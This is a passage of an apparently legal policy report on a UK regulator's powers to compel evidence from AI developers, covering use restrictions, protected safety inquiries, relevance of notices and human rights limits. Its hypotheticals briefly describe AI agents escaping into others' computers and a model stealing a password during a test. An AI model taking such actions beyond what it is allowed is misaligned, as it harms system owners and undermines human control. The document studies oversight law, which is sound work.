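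## Limits on how compelled answers may be used

A use restriction is a statutory rule that limits how a compelled answer can be used against the person who gave it. If an AI access Act contained one, an engineer questioned under request 5 of the sample notice would have to explain why the controls failed, but prosecutors could not normally use her explanation to convict her. Most use restrictions apply only to criminal trials and cover only the answer, not the evidence that investigators find by following it up.

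### From Saunders to Schedule 3

The breach in *Saunders* was the use of compelled answers at trial, so the government could keep its investigators' powers and change only the rules of evidence. It began with guidance to prosecutors. Hansard (1998) records that on 4 February 1998 the Attorney General told them not to rely on compelled answers in any prosecution, whichever regulator had obtained them, except for offences such as perjury that arose from giving the evidence. He also restricted the use of compelled answers in cross-examination. LCCSA's *R v Frank Faryab* (1999), a case note from a London solicitors' association, reports that a year later the Court of Appeal applied the guidance to a compulsory interview under insolvency law and held that the answers were inadmissible.

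Parliament then put the rule into section 59 and Schedule 3 of the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, which took effect in April 2000, or January 2001 in Scotland. Schedule 3 amended a list of existing Acts, including those on insurance, insolvency and banking, but did not create a general rule, so an AI access Act would need its own clause.

Under the standard wording, if a person who gave a statement faces a criminal charge, the prosecution may not introduce evidence about the statement or ask about it unless the defendant raises it first. The explanatory notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999* describe a second exception, for prosecutions over the answer itself, such as for refusing to answer, hiding a material fact or lying.

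Some use restrictions have much longer lists of exceptions. The insolvency clause in the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999* lists more than a dozen provisions and lets ministers add offences created by insolvency rules. If an AI Act copied that approach, ministers could create a new offence in regulations and then exempt it from the use restriction.

The reform did not help Saunders himself. In *R v Lyons* (2002), the House of Lords upheld the convictions of Saunders and his co-defendants because the law at the time of their trial had expressly allowed prosecutors to use the answers.

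### A modern clause

Section 120 of the Online Safety Act 2023 is a recent example. It covers any "explanation given, or information provided" in response to Ofcom's main investigative powers, including written notices, interviews and audits. It does not mention documents, so a prosecutor would argue that an existing email remains usable even if the company produced it under a notice. The section protects the "person" who answered, which in an Act normally includes a company, but only "in criminal proceedings".

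The first of two exceptions covers a list of offences that mostly concern false statements to Ofcom. Without it, a recipient could lie freely, because the false statement would be inadmissible if they were prosecuted for making it.

The second exception applies only if the defendant gives evidence inconsistent with the earlier answer and the defence has itself raised that answer. If an engineer tells Ofcom that she saw an alert at two in the morning, then tells a jury that she saw nothing until noon, the prosecutor cannot confront her with the interview unless her own side brings it up.

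Section 2 of the Criminal Justice Act 1987, which lets the Serious Fraud Office compel answers, originally required only the inconsistency, and Schedule 3 added the other condition. That condition stops a prosecutor from deterring a defendant from giving evidence by threatening to use the interview, but it also makes a false account at trial harder to expose. Nor would the interview normally help to prosecute the defendant for perjury at that trial, because the Perjury Act offence on section 120's list concerns unsworn statements.

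### The new interview notices

An engineer at an AI developer could already face a compulsory interview if an incident exposed personal data. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let the Information Commissioner issue an "interview notice" if the Commissioner suspects an organisation of breaking data protection law. The notice can require current and former staff to attend and answer questions. Refusal can lead to a civil penalty of up to £17.5 million, even for an individual, although any penalty would have to be proportionate.

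The 2025 Act combines a use restriction with the partial privilege that already applied to information notices. Under section 148B of the Data Protection Act 2018, the engineer can refuse to reveal evidence of hacking but must answer questions about offences under the Data Protection Act itself. Prosecutors cannot use what she says to convict her of those offences, subject to exceptions much like Ofcom's.

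The two protections leave a gap. If the engineer does not realise that she can refuse to answer, and describes conduct that amounts to hacking, the use restriction does not apply to a hacking prosecution. A prosecutor would say that she chose to answer. Her lawyer would have to ask the judge to exclude the interview as unfair, and would point out that the notice must explain the suspected breach, the consequences of not complying and the rights of appeal, but need not mention her right to refuse.

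An AI Act could avoid this problem by requiring answers about every offence and restricting the use of those answers in all prosecutions except those for lying or obstruction. Investigators would get a full account, and the engineer would not need to work out during the interview which Act she might have broken.

### Where an answer leads

Derivative use means using a compelled answer to find other evidence, rather than putting the answer itself before a court. The clauses described above do not prohibit it.

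Suppose the regulator interviews an engineer about the escaped agents in request 4. She says an alert reached her at 2.10 am, she saved the agents' network traffic to a log on a test server, and she restarted the agents at 2.30. Investigators had not known about the log, so they demand it from the developer. It shows that someone using her account restarted the agents at 2.30. If she knew by then that the agents were inside someone else's computers, she may have committed an offence under the Computer Misuse Act.

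At her trial, a clause like section 120 would exclude the interview but not the log. The prosecutor could not tell the jury that she had led investigators to the log, but could call a technician to explain what it showed. Her lawyers could ask the judge to exclude it under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which covers prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings unfair. They would cite *De Legé*, because the authorities learned of the log only by compelling her to speak.

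The prosecutor would probably win, because the log existed before the interview and the developer supplied it. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 7 of 2000)* (2001, on BAILII), the Court of Appeal held that prosecutors could use a bankrupt's existing financial records against him even though the law had compelled him to hand them over. The Attorney General argued that bankrupts lose some protection against self-incrimination in return for the benefits of bankruptcy. An engineer gets no comparable benefit from an AI inquiry, but the distinction between statements and existing records would still count against her.

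The use restriction would matter more if six engineers shared the account, because the log would then show only that someone had restarted the agents. Her inadmissible answer would be the only evidence that she did it.

American law gives witnesses more protection. In *Kastigar v United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government could compel incriminating testimony only if it used neither the testimony nor any evidence derived from it to prosecute the witness. Prosecutors must prove that their evidence came from an independent source, which can be very hard. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on television under this kind of immunity. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

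A similar rule for AI incidents could have the same effect, because engineers would discuss the incident with each other and investigators would share what they had heard. Parliament could limit the damage by prohibiting derivative use only against the individual who answered. Prosecutors could then use the log against the developer, but would need to obtain it independently before using it against the engineer.

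### Other defendants and civil claims

The words "against that person" mean that the regulator can still use an engineer's answers against her manager or employer. In a criminal trial, the hearsay rules would usually require the prosecutor to call her as a witness instead of reading out the transcript. Civil courts admit hearsay much more readily.

Who receives the notice therefore determines who can claim the use restriction. A developer that answers the regulator's written questions can claim it for those answers, but not for what an engineer says when the regulator interviews her by name. A regulator building a case against a company has a reason to interview its staff individually. Likewise, the engineer's protection would not cover a written answer in which the company blames her.

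Most use restrictions do not apply to civil claims. If the agents had damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital could sue the developer, and section 120 would not stop it from using interview transcripts it had lawfully obtained. Such a clause also would not prevent the engineer's employer from dismissing her for what she had admitted. In *Official Receiver v Stern* (2000), the Court of Appeal allowed compelled answers to be used in proceedings to ban directors from running companies. It did not regard those proceedings as criminal, and left questions of unfairness to the trial judge.

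### When a civil penalty counts as criminal

A regulator's fine can be a civil penalty in UK law but a criminal one under Article 6. The European Court of Human Rights set out the test in *Engel v Netherlands* (1976). It looks at how national law classifies the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe the possible penalty is. A state cannot avoid Article 6 by calling a punishment civil, because either of the other two factors can be enough to make it criminal.

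In *Napp Pharmaceutical Holdings v Director General of Fair Trading* (2002), the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal treated the proceedings as criminal for the purposes of Article 6. It still applied the civil standard of proof, but required strong and convincing evidence. The competition regulator had fined Napp £3.21 million for selling morphine tablets to hospitals at very low prices while charging much more for patients outside hospital. The tribunal reduced the fine to £2.2 million.

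A fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue for breaking AI safety law would almost certainly count as criminal under *Engel*. But "criminal" in a clause like section 120 probably has its ordinary domestic meaning. If so, the clause would not stop the regulator from using a developer's compelled answers when fining it, and the developer would have to rely on Article 6 directly. A court might also use section 3 of the Human Rights Act to read the clause more widely.

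If the court adopted the *Orkem* rule, the developer could object to the use of a forced admission but probably not of factual answers. In *Jussila v Finland* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Article 6 applies less strictly to penalties outside the "hard core" of criminal law, such as the tax surcharge in that case. An individual engineer facing a large personal fine would have a better claim than her employer.

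Section 174 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 excludes compelled statements from most criminal trials of the person who made them, and from proceedings to fine that person for market abuse, such as insider dealing. An AI Act could do the same for fines on individuals. If the exclusion also covered fines on companies, the regulator would need to prove its case from logs, test results and the evidence of staff, which seems achievable for most technical failures.

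### The Shoreham air crash

Air accident investigators can offer witnesses limits on disclosure as well as on use. On 22 August 2015, a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a road during a stunt at the Shoreham air show in West Sussex, killing 11 people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigated to prevent future accidents, while the police investigated possible crimes. The police wanted some of the AAIB's material, which the AAIB could lawfully release only if the High Court agreed.

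The court had to decide whether the benefits of disclosure outweighed the harm to that investigation and future ones. The police sought Hill's statements, film from cockpit cameras, and the results of later experiments and tests, but got only the film, according to the AAIB's *Shoreham High Court Judgment* (2016).

In *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), Mr Justice Singh in the High Court found it "almost inconceivable" that a court could properly release statements made to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). He reasoned that release would make future witnesses less candid, and so make accidents harder to prevent. It would also be unfair, because the AAIB can compel answers and had no clear practice of cautioning people first. The police could interview the pilot, Andrew Hill, under caution themselves, and apparently had already done so.

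The film was different because it recorded the flight as it happened. The pilots' union argued that disclosure would discourage pilots from carrying cameras. The judge was not persuaded, since pilots installed these cameras for leisure and commercial reasons and would continue to do so. He released the film on agreed conditions. The police could show it only to experts, prosecutors and any defendants with their lawyers, and had to return it once any criminal proceedings ended.

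The police also wanted reports on test flights and on the aircraft's mechanical condition. The judge refused, but gave his reasons in a confidential annex, so the decision offers little guidance on safety tests generally. A jury acquitted Hill of manslaughter in 2019.

An AI inquiry could draw a similar line between what people say afterwards and what machines record at the time. The engineer's interview resembles Hill's statements, and the agents' logs resemble the film. Developers would probably keep logs even if prosecutors could see them, because they use them to find faults and bill customers. Staff messages are harder to classify. They are written at the time, but engineers who expected the police to read them might write less during an emergency.

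### Protected material in health investigations

The *Health and Care Act 2022* gives similar protection to patient safety investigations in England. It created the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which began work in October 2023. HSSIB looks for risks to patients and may not decide who was to blame. Its investigators can demand answers, documents and equipment, but a person may refuse to provide anything that might incriminate them or that legal professional privilege covers.

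Almost everything HSSIB holds about an incident is "protected material" unless it is already lawfully public. Staff who knowingly disclose it without authority commit an offence. Other public bodies cannot use their own statutory powers to obtain it, except for some powers within the competence of the devolved legislatures. HSSIB publishes its final reports, but they are inadmissible in civil and criminal cases, employment tribunals and professional disciplinary proceedings unless the High Court orders otherwise.

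This arrangement largely prevents derivative use. If the engineer described her log to a body like HSSIB, that body could not normally tell the police where to look. The police could still find the original by searching the developer's servers, because the protection covers what the investigator holds, not the developer's own copy.

Schedule 14 of the *Health and Care Act 2022* contains the main exceptions. HSSIB can disclose material to someone able to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public, but only as much as that person needs. It can also disclose material to help prosecute people who obstruct or lie to its investigators. Anyone else who wants the material must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to investigations and to patient safety. An AI inquiry would need the first exception, since it might discover that agents were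 still active on a company's server and have to warn the company.

The scope of the secrecy was controversial. *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body*, an MDU Journal article published by an organisation that defends doctors, says the government originally meant coroners to have access. It argues that doctors need the protection to cooperate without fear of blame. In Hodge Jones & Allen's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, a solicitor acting for a patient takes the opposite view. She says her client had an arguable right to see an investigation's documents before the Act imposed a "cloak of secrecy".

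### Whether AI incidents need the same protection

The case for protected AI inquiries depends on engineers knowing things that logs do not show. A log can record that nobody stopped the agents for three hours, but only the staff can explain why. They may have learned to ignore the alert after earlier false alarms, or been afraid to interrupt an expensive training run. Other developers may have the same problems, and could fix them if they heard about them in time. A use restriction gives staff less reason to speak openly than a protected inquiry would, because they could still lose their jobs over their answers, or the answers could help someone to sue their employer.

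There is less evidence for this effect on candour than its supporters suggest. Singh thought it obvious for witness statements, but he also described a Canadian case in which Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the release of a cockpit recording for a civil claim and noted that nobody had produced evidence of a chilling effect. Compulsion also makes the comparison uncertain, since a witness who must answer can still be vague, and it is hard to measure what she leaves out.

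Protecting an inquiry's material from disclosure would hinder prosecutors more in an AI case than in an air crash case. Singh agreed that the police did not need some of the AAIB's technical work because they could investigate those matters themselves. A police force could hire an engineer to examine a wrecked jet, but it could not easily reproduce a frontier model's behaviour without the model, the original prompts and a lot of computing power. If the protected inquiry were the only body with all of these, secrecy could prevent a prosecution from starting.

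Victims would also lose access to some evidence. A hospital that sued the developer could use ordinary court procedures to obtain the original logs, but not the inquiry's interviews. Even if the inquiry's published report explained what had gone wrong, the hospital might have to prove it all again. The developer would benefit from these limits, although it is much better able to defend itself than a nurse or a pilot.

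The best compromise is probably to keep interviews and investigators' working papers out of court, but not logs, model versions or test results. An AI Act could require the developer to preserve this technical evidence so that police and claimants could seek their own copies. The Act could also withdraw protection from anyone who deliberately deceived the inquiry.

### Whether testers should also punish

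An organisation that both tests models and fines developers would know which failures to punish, but developers would have a reason to tell it as little as possible. The US Federal Aviation Administration met this problem in the 1970s, when it set up a scheme for pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. It removes the names before sharing what it learns.

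The impact assessments for the *Health Bill* included a plan to transfer the work of the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The government abandoned the plan in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The decision keeps HSSIB separate from the regulator, but it does not prove that a combined body would have failed.

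For AI, separating testing from enforcement matters less for the tests themselves than for the conversations between testers and engineers. Trust in the tester does not affect a model's score, and a statute could compel query access regardless of who requested it. But testers also need engineers to tell them which tools bring out a model's abilities and which results looked strange. A notice can require this help but does not ensure that it is useful. This supports the Commons committee's plan to keep enforcement separate from AISI.

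Complete separation would go too far, because AISI should be able to tell the regulator if it finds that a model could disable a hospital network. A statute could let AISI pass on test results and warnings of serious danger, while protecting what staff said in confidence to help the testers. If the regulator wanted to impose a fine, it could then conduct its own interviews, with a use restriction. Some engineers would have to answer the same questions twice, but they would know each time how their answers could be used.

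## Whether the demand is relevant, specific and reasonable

Most of what the sample notice demands is neither privileged nor incriminating, so the developer's usual objection would be that the regulator does not need it. Even if no human right is involved, a public body must use a statutory power rationally, within the wording of the Act and only for the Act's purposes. These limits apply to every item in the notice, including the weights and the customer logs. They seldom remove a regulator's power to ask, but a developer can use them to narrow a broad demand.

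### Purpose, wording and rationality

The rule that a statutory power must be used for its intended purpose comes from *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). Dairy farmers in south-east England complained that the Milk Marketing Board paid them too little compared with farmers elsewhere. An Act let the minister refer such complaints to a committee, but he refused, partly because he might have had to act on its findings. The House of Lords held that even an apparently unlimited discretion must be used to promote the policy and objects of the Act, and ordered him to reconsider. The committee eventually sided with the farmers, but the minister rejected its advice.

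Under *Padfield*, an AI regulator could demand test results to judge whether a model was safe, but not to help a British competitor copy it. Proving an improper purpose is difficult because the regulator will state a proper one in its notice. The pharmacy in *Doorstep Dispensaree* argued improper purpose and lost. To succeed, a developer would probably need an internal email or a whistle-blower.

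The regulator must also stay within the wording of the Act. The Serious Fraud Office lost the KBR case because its own Act did not let it demand documents that a foreign company held abroad.

The classic case on rationality is *Associated Provincial Picture Houses v Wednesbury Corporation* (1948), in which a cinema challenged a council's ban on children under 15 attending on Sundays. The Court of Appeal upheld the ban, saying it could intervene only if no reasonable council could have imposed it. Judges now also look for serious flaws in an official's reasoning, but a judge who thought the regulator had asked for too much could still find the demand rational.

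### Three statutory tests

Parliament can let courts examine a demand more closely by writing a stricter test into the Act. For example, the regulator might demand a year of customer logs under request 6, and the developer might say a month would be enough.

Schedule 36 to the *Finance Act 2008* lets HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, demand what is "reasonably required by the officer for the purpose of checking the taxpayer's tax position". If the taxpayer appeals, HMRC has to prove that the demand meets this test, and the tribunal decides for itself whether it does. The tribunal can confirm the notice, vary it or set it aside, as the First-tier Tribunal explained in *Jupiter Online Ltd*. If an AI Act used the same words and gave the same right of appeal, the regulator would have to justify the other eleven months, and a tribunal that wasn't persuaded could cut the demand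 to one month.

Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can demand "any information that they require" to exercise its online safety functions, or to decide whether to exercise them. Those purposes include research and preparing guidance. The Act gives no appeal against the notice itself, so a company would have to seek judicial review. If the quoted words were the only limit on the power, the court would ask only whether Ofcom could rationally think that it needed, for example, a year of logs, and Ofcom probably could.

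Section 137 of the Communications Act 2003 allows Ofcom to demand information from telecoms companies only if the demand is "proportionate to the use to which the information is to be put". A court can therefore compare the burden of the demand with how the regulator will use the information. If a regulator wanted to estimate how often customers misuse an AI model, a random sample of conversations would be enough, and a year of logs would be hard to justify. If it was tracing one customer's attacks, a year of that customer's logs might be proportionate. This comparison is simpler than the four-part proportionality test in human rights law, and it applies whether or not a Convention right is involved.

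The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand "any information that they require", but section 100(4) imposes almost the same duty of proportionality as telecoms law. An AI Act that copied the phrase but left out that subsection would give the AI regulator more freedom than Ofcom has.

Section 137 also restricts when Ofcom can demand information. Ofcom normally needs a complaint, an open investigation or a reason to suspect a breach before it can use this power to check whether a company has broken one of the general rules for telecoms providers. A similar condition in an AI Act would suit the incident inquiry in requests 4 and 5. But it would prevent most tests before release, because the regulator usually has no breach to suspect at that stage.

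### What a notice must state

An Ofcom notice under the *Online Safety Act 2023* must specify or describe the information Ofcom requires, explain why, and state the form of the answer, the deadline and the consequences of refusal. If Ofcom wants to watch a system remotely, it must give at least seven days' notice. Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager who can reasonably be expected to ensure compliance, and must then warn that person of the consequences if the company fails to comply.

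The sample notice would not meet this standard, because it lists seven items but does not state a purpose, format, deadline or warning. A missing detail does not always make a notice void, since courts ask whether Parliament intended that result. But without a stated purpose, the developer could not tell which of its test results were relevant.

Under section 105Z28 of the *Communications Act 2003*, a minister who demands information about high-risk telecoms suppliers can withhold the reasons on national security grounds, but the demand must still be proportionate. An AI Act might need the same exception, because the regulator's reason for testing a model could be secret intelligence about who plans to misuse it.

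### Tax notices that went too far

Tax law has produced many challenges to broad notices. One concerned Parker Hannifin (GB), part of an international group that had refinanced its internal debts with a £238 million bond. HMRC suspected that the group had done this partly to obtain tax relief. In 2019 it ordered the company to search its directors' emails over about three years for terms such as "avoidance" and "Barbados", and to hand over everything the search found.

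The search produced more than 11,000 emails. Some contained the phrase "for the avoidance of doubt", some mentioned holidays in Barbados, and over 1,600 concerned staff matters such as maternity leave and pensions. The accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) reviewed the results for the company and sent HMRC the 1,695 emails they considered relevant. About four hours later, an HMRC officer who had not looked at any of those emails demanded the rest.

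In *Parker Hannifin (GB) Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal accepted that HMRC could describe documents by search terms. It relied on a 1997 Court of Appeal decision about Ulster Bank, which held that tax officials could demand classes of documents without knowing whether any existed. But the tribunal found HMRC's notice "far too wide". HMRC had conceded that 44% of the withheld emails were irrelevant, but still wanted others, about unrelated financing, because they might give useful context. The tribunal agreed with the company that this was a fishing expedition.

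The judge said she would have set the notice aside if the company had appealed before PwC did its work. Instead, she varied it to exclude everything PwC had found irrelevant, so the company had nothing more to hand over.

HMRC's stated purpose also limited what it received. It was investigating both the reasons for the bond and the prices group companies charged each other, but its covering letter mentioned only the tax deductions. The First-tier Tribunal therefore accepted that PwC had been right to ignore the pricing question. Likewise, if an AI regulator gave hacking as its only reason for a demand, the developer could leave out results about biological weapons.

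In 2026 HMRC lost completely against Lifeplus Europe, the British subsidiary of an American company. Since 2016 HMRC had been checking the prices the two companies charged each other. By the hearing it had received 29,000 emails, visited the business and interviewed staff, but it still wanted the American parent's accounts. According to Pinsent Masons' *Taxpayer successfully challenges HMRC information notice in long-running transfer pricing row*, the tribunal found that the accounts would not help, because the pricing method did not rely on them. HMRC had brought pricing specialists to the hearing but called none of them to give evidence, and the tribunal counted this against HMRC.

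KPMG's *Accounts and the limits of power* reports a second reason for the decision, which was that the accounts were not in the subsidiary's "possession or power". HMRC had argued that the two companies shared directors, but the tribunal treated them as separate. If the regulator served a notice on an American AI developer's London subsidiary, the developer could similarly argue that test results held in California were not in the subsidiary's possession or power. The Act would need to let the regulator serve the parent company directly.

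Tribunals sometimes rewrite a notice themselves. HMRC suspected Metropolitan International Schools of underpaying tax and demanded "all computer records" and other material from it. Ross Martin's *Scope of Schedule 36 notice reduced by FTT* reports that in 2021 the tribunal decided HMRC had no grounds to think the company's record-keeping was inaccurate. RPC's *Tribunal reduces scope of Schedule 36 Information Notices* describes the tribunal's versions of the notices as significantly modified.

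### TC Coombs and the presumption of regularity

All three companies had a right of appeal. A developer that could only seek judicial review would find it much harder to win, as the stockbrokers T. C. Coombs did.

The Inland Revenue was investigating Ramsden, a trader who had worked on commission for the firm Coombs. With the consent of an independent tax commissioner, it ordered Coombs to produce records about several companies. Coombs said that six of them had nothing to do with Ramsden, and produced sworn statements from people who ran them. The Revenue would not tell the court why it thought otherwise, partly because it had promised a source confidentiality. The Court of Appeal quashed the demand for the six companies' records because the Revenue had not answered Coombs's evidence.

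The House of Lords restored the demand in *Ex parte T. C. Coombs & Co* (1991). It relied on the presumption of regularity, under which courts assume that officials acted lawfully until someone shows otherwise. Coombs had to prove facts inconsistent with the inspector having reasonable grounds. The sworn statements failed to do this because they did not rule out that Ramsden had an interest in the companies through trusts or nominees.

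Lord Lowry acknowledged that this makes a notice hard to challenge. The recipient has to prove that another person's opinion was not reasonable, not merely that it was incorrect, and usually has to do so without seeing the evidence behind it. This did not alarm him, because he thought Parliament had meant the commissioner to be the real safeguard. The Revenue had to tell the commissioner everything it knew that might count against the notice. If it held something back, the notice would almost certainly be void.

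Coombs also argued that the word "reasonable" in the tax legislation entitled the court to examine the evidence for itself. Lord Lowry disagreed. In that legislation the word described the inspector's opinion, whereas in Schedule 36 it describes HMRC's need for the document. This difference, along with the right of appeal, helps to explain why the Revenue could stay silent and win in 1991, but its silence counted against it in *Lifeplus*.

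An AI regulator that could send notices without anyone's approval would get less help from *Coombs*, because Lord Lowry put great weight on the commissioner's consent. The presumption would still apply to the regulator's own decision, but judges now expect public bodies to explain their decisions candidly in judicial review. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can examine national security evidence in a closed hearing, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party's interests. A regulator that relied on secret intelligence might therefore have to show it to a judge, though not to the developer.

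### Why most challenges fail, and how some succeed

Even on a full appeal, the regulator does not have to show much. Both sides in *Parker Hannifin* accepted that HMRC can usually demand a document that "might be relevant". Decisions quoted in Tax Journal's *Information notices* allow HMRC some uncertainty or speculation, but not "mere speculation" or fishing for possible issues. In a case reported in Taxation's *Tax authority was not on a fishing expedition*, a company director who lived abroad unsuccessfully argued that HMRC was fishing. The tribunal found that HMRC had sent him a "carefully drawn-up list" instead of asking for everything available.

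A developer that complained only about the cost of complying would probably lose too. It would do better to produce figures, as Parker Hannifin did when it showed how many items HMRC's search terms had caught in each of twelve categories. The company had also offered to pay a law firm of HMRC's choice to check PwC's work, but HMRC had refused. A developer could sort a random sample of its test results and show that, for example, nine in ten measured translation quality or speed.

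The regulator's explanations can also be evidence against it. In *Avonside Roofing Ltd* (First-tier Tribunal, 2021), HMRC had a valid reason to check the company's tax but could not show that it needed the documents. Most of its explanations were about whether Avonside had been careless in its tax planning, when the relevant question was whether the company had taken reasonable care over its tax return.

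A regulator that ignores its own published guidance takes a similar risk. The *Lifeplus* tribunal criticised HMRC for ignoring its own guidance. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* says it is non-binding, but public bodies normally need a good reason to depart from a published policy.

### Redrafting "all evaluation results"

Request 3 asks for the developer's existing internal test results, which effectively means all its evaluation results. Developers test successive versions of a model during training, so the request could cover thousands of scores on anything from chemistry to politeness. HMRC once asked a property company for "any exchanges of correspondence" about a purchase. According to Ross Martin's *Information notices*, a tribunal accepted that HMRC needed some of the correspondence but found the request too broad and vague because HMRC could have been more specific.

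An AI regulator could be more specific like this:

> The regulator is assessing whether the model could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. It will use the information below to decide which tests to carry out before release. Please supply: (a) within 7 days, a list of every evaluation of these abilities completed in the past six months, with its date, the version of the model and whether safeguards were on; (b) within 14 days, the scores and any written report for each evaluation on the list; and (c) within 21 days, the prompts, tools and full transcripts for every evaluation in which the model exceeded the company's own threshold for extra safeguards, and for up to ten others that the regulator will choose from the list. Send the list as a spreadsheet and everything else as searchable files, using the regulator's secure system. You need not supply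 legally privileged material. You may be fined if you fail to comply without reasonable excuse.

The developer could still ask for more time, but would struggle to argue that the notice is a fishing expedition. The notice lists the dangers, covers a limited period and explains how the regulator will use the answers. The most burdensome part, the transcripts, covers only the most worrying results and a small sample of the rest. Testers need that sample to check whether a low score came from a harmless model or a weak test.

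The regulator would still miss some useful results. An ordinary coding test in which the model unexpectedly stole a password might not appear on a list of hacking evaluations. The developer also decides what belongs on the list. The Act could penalise a knowingly incomplete list, but the penalty would not apply to an honest mistake.

### Searching for unknown capabilities

The redrafted request works because the regulator knows which dangers concern it. But testers also look for abilities that nobody has predicted, and they cannot name documents about those in advance.

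Query access under request 1 avoids much of this difficulty. The regulator would be asking for access to one identified model, so the notice could be precise even if the testers did not know what they would find. If discovering what new models can do were one of the regulator's functions under the Act, open-ended testing would serve that purpose. The developer could still dispute the number of weeks, the number of queries and how much help its staff must give. The notice could limit each of these and let the regulator extend the limits if it gave reasons.

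Demands for documents and logs need a different approach. The regulator could ask for them in stages, as the redrafted request does, but a developer could contest each stage and might release the model before the last one. Staged requests would therefore work best if the regulator could also delay the release until it had the answers.

The Act could instead define the risk areas that a notice may cover, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. Developers could then prepare the right records in advance, and courts would have a clear test of relevance. But a fixed list would leave out dangers that nobody foresaw when Parliament wrote it. Ministers could add new areas by regulations if the Act let them, though probably not quickly enough for a model due for release the following week. A final category of "any other serious risk to the public" would cover unforeseen dangers, but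 it would also bring back much of the uncertainty that the list was meant to remove.

A third option is to copy the Online Safety Act and allow notices for research. The regulator could then ask for a broad set of records without suspecting any particular danger, and almost anything about the model's behaviour would be relevant. The main limit would be the duty to keep the demand proportionate to the intended use of the records, but a court cannot easily apply that duty if the regulator does not yet know how it will use them.

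An outside reviewer, like PwC in *Parker Hannifin*, would not solve the problem either. PwC could separate the relevant emails because it knew that HMRC was asking about one bond. A reviewer looking for an unknown ability would have no such question to guide the search, and could discard the most important transcript as irrelevant. AISI's specialists would be more likely to recognise it. The regulator could ask the developer to let the specialists read a random sample of test transcripts on the developer's computers, and then demand copies only of those that raised a concern. Less material would leave the company, but a small sample could easily miss a rare ability.

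## Proportionality under the Human Rights Act

A relevant and precise demand can still breach the developer's human rights. The Human Rights Act requires the regulator to respect Convention rights whenever the AI statute leaves it a choice. A company is most likely to rely on the rights that protect its premises, correspondence and property. These rights are qualified, which means that the state can interfere with them for a good enough reason. Judges first ask whether the law sets clear enough limits on the power, and then whether the interference is proportionate. Most of the sample notice would probably pass both tests. The demand for the weights in request 2 is the most vulnerable to challenge, because testers can often learn what they need without taking a copy.

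### Premises, correspondence and property

Article 8 of the Convention protects private and family life, "home" and "correspondence". In *Niemietz v Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights extended this protection to business premises, holding that a "home" could include a professional person's office. Officials in that case had searched a lawyer's office to find out who had written an insulting letter to a judge. The court extended the protection to companies in *Société Colas Est v France* (2002). Inspectors investigating collusion over French road-building contracts had raided 56 firms without a judge's warrant and taken thousands of documents. The court found a breach because the inspectors had very wide powers and the law provided too few safeguards against abuse.

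Companies still get less protection than people. In *Niemietz* the court said that states might have more freedom to interfere where business premises or activities were involved, and it has repeated the point since.

Article 8 would cover the staff messages in request 4 and the customers' conversations in request 6, because both are correspondence. A developer would find it easier to defend weights as property under Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the Convention than as correspondence, because weights are not messages between people.

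English law does not generally treat information as property, but the Protocol protects "possessions", a wider category. In *Veolia ES Nottinghamshire Ltd v Nottinghamshire County Council & Ors* (2010), a local elector used a right to inspect council accounts to request a waste company's contract and invoices. The Court of Appeal held that confidential commercial information could be a possession. Local Government Lawyer reports that Lord Justice Rix therefore read the inspection right as excluding information protected by the Convention. The judges also thought that anyone who saw confidential information should use it only for the audit, according to The Construction Index's *PFI contract information was confidential*.

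A developer probably has a stronger claim to protection for a frontier model's weights than the contractor had for its waste contract in *Veolia*, because the weights cost far more to create and lose much of their value if a rival gets them. But the elector in *Veolia* could have shown the contract to other people, whereas a regulator would have to keep the weights secret, and the developer could go on selling access to its model. A court would therefore probably treat a compelled copy as a restriction on the developer's control of its property rather than as confiscation, which a state can rarely justify without paying compensation.

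### Developers based abroad

States owe Convention rights to everyone within their "jurisdiction", which usually means their territory. The government might therefore argue that a developer in San Francisco has no Convention rights. The developer's best answer is *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023). Joshua Wieder lived in Florida and Claudio Guarnieri in Berlin, and both believed that British intelligence agencies might have intercepted their communications. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, refused to investigate their complaints because they lived outside the UK.

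The European Court of Human Rights held that the men could complain. Privacy International's *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders* quotes the court's reasoning that an interference happens where communications are "intercepted, searched, examined and used", which in this case was Britain. If AISI studied a copy of the weights in London, an American developer could make the same argument. It could also cite *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005), in which the court accepted that a Turkish airline could complain about Ireland's seizure of an aircraft it had leased, although the airline lost on other grounds.

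*Wieder* concerned secret surveillance that the UK carried out from its own territory, as Brick Court Chambers' *UK's secret surveillance of overseas targets within Convention jurisdiction* (2023) explains. The judgment does not settle what happens if the model stays abroad, for example if an access notice orders a company to open a server in Oregon to British testers. Tzanou (2023) criticises its reasoning as "laconic and largely undertheorised". The UK had also accepted that it breached Article 8 if the Convention applied, so the court did not have to decide how much protection a foreigner gets.

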